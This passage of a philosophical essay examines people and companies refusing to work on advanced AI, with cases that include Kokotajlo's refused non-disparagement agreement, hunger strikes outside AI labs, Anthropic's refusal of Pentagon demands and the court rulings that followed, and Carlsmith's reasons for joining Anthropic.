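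Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal had the clearest result. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept the equity. His resignation probably did little to slow OpenAI, but his refusal to sign helped free other former employees to criticise it.

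### Fasting outside the offices

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for about a month. He called on the company's managers and staff to stop their work on AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and both ended their fasts before the month was over. Trazzi wanted the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other companies did the same. The strikers attracted some press coverage, but neither company agreed to their demands.

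The three were outsiders dissociating themselves from something other people were doing, as Hill's theory allows. They weren't refusing to take part, because nobody had asked them to build anything. They met the requirements of a protest, since they went to the people responsible and stated their demands. Trazzi's demand was modest, because Hassabis could have accepted it without giving up any advantage over his rivals.

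It is harder to say whether fasting is a fitting protest against AI. Giving up food has no more to do with AI than giving up chocolate has to do with missiles. But hunger strikes have a long history, especially in prisons, so people understand them as a last resort for the powerless. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone also needs a response that isn't absurdly small, and a month without food comes closer to meeting Flanigan's standard of adequacy than a post on X.

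Unlike a resignation, a hunger strike may also pressure people into giving in just to save the striker's life. If Hassabis had said what Trazzi wanted for that reason, he would have said it without agreeing. A striker who dies also can't keep campaigning. Stopping early was therefore consistent with caring about the cause, and arguably better evidence of it than holding out to the end.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

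In February 2026, between Reichstadter's hunger strike and Coxon's resignation, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department. The company sold the department its AI model, Claude, under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei on 24 February to accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

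According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply it. Amodei said the company could not in good conscience agree. Hegseth applied the label on 3 March. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

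Two courts then reached opposite results on parallel designations made under different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

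The judge in California focused on what Anthropic had said, while the majority in Washington focused on what it could do. A refusal usually involves both, because a supplier that refuses a particular use expresses an attitude and also tells the customer that it may be unreliable. The government has a reasonable interest in knowing whether a contractor might withhold something in a war, but that interest doesn't by itself justify punishing a contractor for disagreeing with it.

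On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

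By the standards applied to the engineer, this was an unusually clear refusal, because Anthropic named two uses and gave its answer to the official who had asked. Amodei also took care to limit the refusal. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says he believes deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and boasts that Anthropic was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks. People can refuse one part of an enterprise without rejecting the whole, as Jägerstätter did when he refused to fight but offered to serve as a medical orderly. A pacifist would nevertheless find Amodei's support for military uses of AI damning.

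The department can buy AI from other companies, so Anthropic could not prevent either use by refusing. It also lost whatever influence it had as a supplier. But a contract allowing all lawful uses would have left it no right to object to the uses that concerned it most.

It is easy to accuse a company of acting out of self-protection, because it has a brand to look after. Standing up to the Pentagon may have won Anthropic customers and helped it to recruit. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, assured readers that the vast majority of its customers were unaffected, so the cost was smaller than the label suggested. Still, the company refused before it knew how far the government would go. People inside a large firm will also have had different motives, and it may be a mistake to look for a single one. Employees and customers can rely on the refusal without knowing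 the motives behind it, since they most need to know which uses the company will reject when doing so is expensive.

Milgram thought his volunteers followed two men in refusing partly because they saw the men come to no harm. Other contractors, by contrast, have now seen Anthropic refuse and end up on a list of security risks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American firms will risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the ruling stands. If so, Anthropic's refusal, however admirable, could make other companies less likely to refuse.

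### People who never applied

Most people who refuse to work on advanced AI do so without resigning from a job or going to court. For example, a student who reads about the risks might choose civil engineering over machine learning, or a programmer might delete a recruiter's message. Nobody knows how many such people there are, because they leave no record.

Outsiders can't tell them apart from people who stay away because they find statistics dull, so their refusals have almost no public meaning and can't count as protests. The student has still acted on her conviction, which has some value for her if Adams is right that opposition can stop being real when a person never acts on it.

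It may not be worth much to anyone else. She could have helped by saying why she chose bridges, especially to friends who were choosing at the same time. The programmer could have turned his refusal into testimony, without losing anything, by sending the recruiter a one-sentence reply. It would be harsh to say that they did wrong by keeping quiet, since nobody can explain herself to every industry she doesn't join. But someone who believes that a company is gambling with everybody's life has a particular occasion to say so when it has just offered her a job.

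People who refuse to work on AI without saying so are the least open to one version of the charge that refusers are protecting themselves. Nobody can accuse them of seeking a reputation, because nobody knows what they did. But they may have been protecting their self-image or avoiding an unpleasant conversation.

### Joining despite doubts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written for years about the risks of AI, announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document describing how it should behave. Carlsmith (2025) defends the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* while accepting most of what the refusers say. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that in a wiser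 world nobody would let any company try.

He thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He joined Anthropic because, given that possibility, he believes the world is probably better with the company in it. An AI company can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models and share what it learns, set an example for the industry, and support regulation with an authority that outsiders lack. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't want to rely on the company to do good when that would severely damage its business.

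Carlsmith also denies that a judgment about Anthropic settles whether he should work there. A person who joins a harmful institution should expect by default to strengthen what it does, but her own work may counteract this, and he thinks some people do good work on safety at companies that do more harm than Anthropic. He grants that good results don't prove that joining is permissible. For that, he relies mainly on a strong intuition that some people he knows in such jobs, including Hubinger, are right to be there. This intuition is weak support, because most people find it hard to believe that their friends' careers are wrong.

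In a footnote, he answers the argument that Anthropic should stop because it should act as it would want every company to act. He replies that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't linked to theirs. This also weakens the evidential term in Nozick's formula. The engineer's refusal was evidence that people who reason as she does were refusing too. A thoughtful researcher's refusal may be evidence about other thoughtful researchers, but it is no reason to expect reckless ones to refuse. If only careful people refuse, the companies will be left with less careful staff.

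Carlsmith also takes seriously the expressive objection that a person known for worrying about AI may, by joining an AI company, signal more trust in it than he has. He accepts that his choice to join Anthropic sends some signal, since he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors. He published his reasons partly so that people could tell how much he was endorsing. He and the company also agreed that he could write freely about AI in general and would need approval only to write about his work there. He says he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave.

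This largely answers the worry about meaning. In the engineer's case, the symbolic score for accepting depended on whether taking the job counted as siding with the killers. Nobody who reads Carlsmith's essay could think that he has sided with recklessness. But many more people will hear that he joined than will read a long essay, and the essay, like an armband, doesn't change what his work contributes to.

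Money complicates the case for joining as well as the case for leaving. A reader commented that anyone who evaluates an AI model's character should make sure he won't lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept equity for now, partly to donate from it and partly for security, freedom and his family, and said he might give it up later. His answer is frank and more believable than one that mentioned only charity. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. He may well mean it, though he has not had to make that choice.

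It is harder to say when Carlsmith would conclude that he was wrong. He says that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally, and that if he decides working there is a mistake, he will admit it and leave. Another reader asked what conditions would make it right for the company to drop out. This is a good question because Muste's professor in Hesse also expected to use her position well, and there was never a day when she had to. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works on Claude's constitution, the current name for the document he went to Anthropic to help with, so he has at least done what he said he was going there to do.

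Coxon and Carlsmith may both have chosen well, because their jobs were different. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. If he thought the companies were moving too fast, doing his job well made things worse, and any good he did by arguing in meetings had to outweigh that harm. Carlsmith went to shape how a model behaves. Someone who shares all their beliefs could reasonably turn down the first job and accept the second.

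### Who pays, and who is at risk

The self-protection charge is strongest against someone who could do valuable safety work but declines because she doesn't want to feel guilty about working for an AI company. She may think nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. But if she believes the work would make a catastrophe less likely, she owes an explanation to the people she might have protected, just as the traveller owes one to the nineteen prisoners.

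Few people are in that position. Many jobs at AI companies have little to do with safety, and a newcomer who hopes to change the company's direction is more likely to spend five years helping it on its current course. Safety researchers can also work at universities, for governments or in independent groups, and Carlsmith himself takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of them. A safety researcher who chooses one of these alternatives has not avoided taking part in wrongdoing at the victims' expense.

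The charge is weaker here than in the missile case for another reason. Adams's point about allies meant little for civilians who would never meet the engineer. If AI threatens everyone, the possible victims include the refuser's neighbours, colleagues and children. They can vote or join him, and they have a practical interest in knowing which people who understand the technology are willing to build it.

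Someone who refuses to work on AI for fear of a catastrophe can't claim to be purely unselfish, because he would die in it too. But since his refusal won't prevent the catastrophe, he has no selfish motive to refuse. If he thinks the end is near, the self-interested choice is surely to take the salary and enjoy it.

### If the work is not wrong

All of this assumes that the work being refused is wrong. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's prediction of extinction preposterous and thinks that people in the industry have convinced one another of it. If Hamiel is right, Coxon gave up his equity over an imaginary danger. His refusal would show that he was sincere, but it would not fit the facts, just as the engineer's refusal would not if her missile could only shoot down other missiles.

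Amodei disagrees for a different reason, since he accepts that there is a danger. He expects careful development of AI to bring cures for most major diseases within a decade. If he is right, refusing to help with that work also means refusing to help the sick. Someone who refuses might still object to weapons or surveillance, but they would have to explain to patients why their treatment should wait.

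Refusers don't have to show that a catastrophe will happen. A man who drives home drunk has wronged the people on the road even if he hits nobody. Coxon accused the companies of gambling, and Carlsmith objects to any private company being able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. If imposing the risk is the wrong, refusing to take part can be a fitting response even if the world survives, as long as the risk was real and the companies had no right to take it.

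Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate, and people who agree on the number disagree about whether the benefits, or the likely behaviour of rivals, could justify the risk. How much someone gives up by refusing can't settle this. Coxon's lost equity is a reason to believe he is frightened, but other people still have to find out whether he is right to be.
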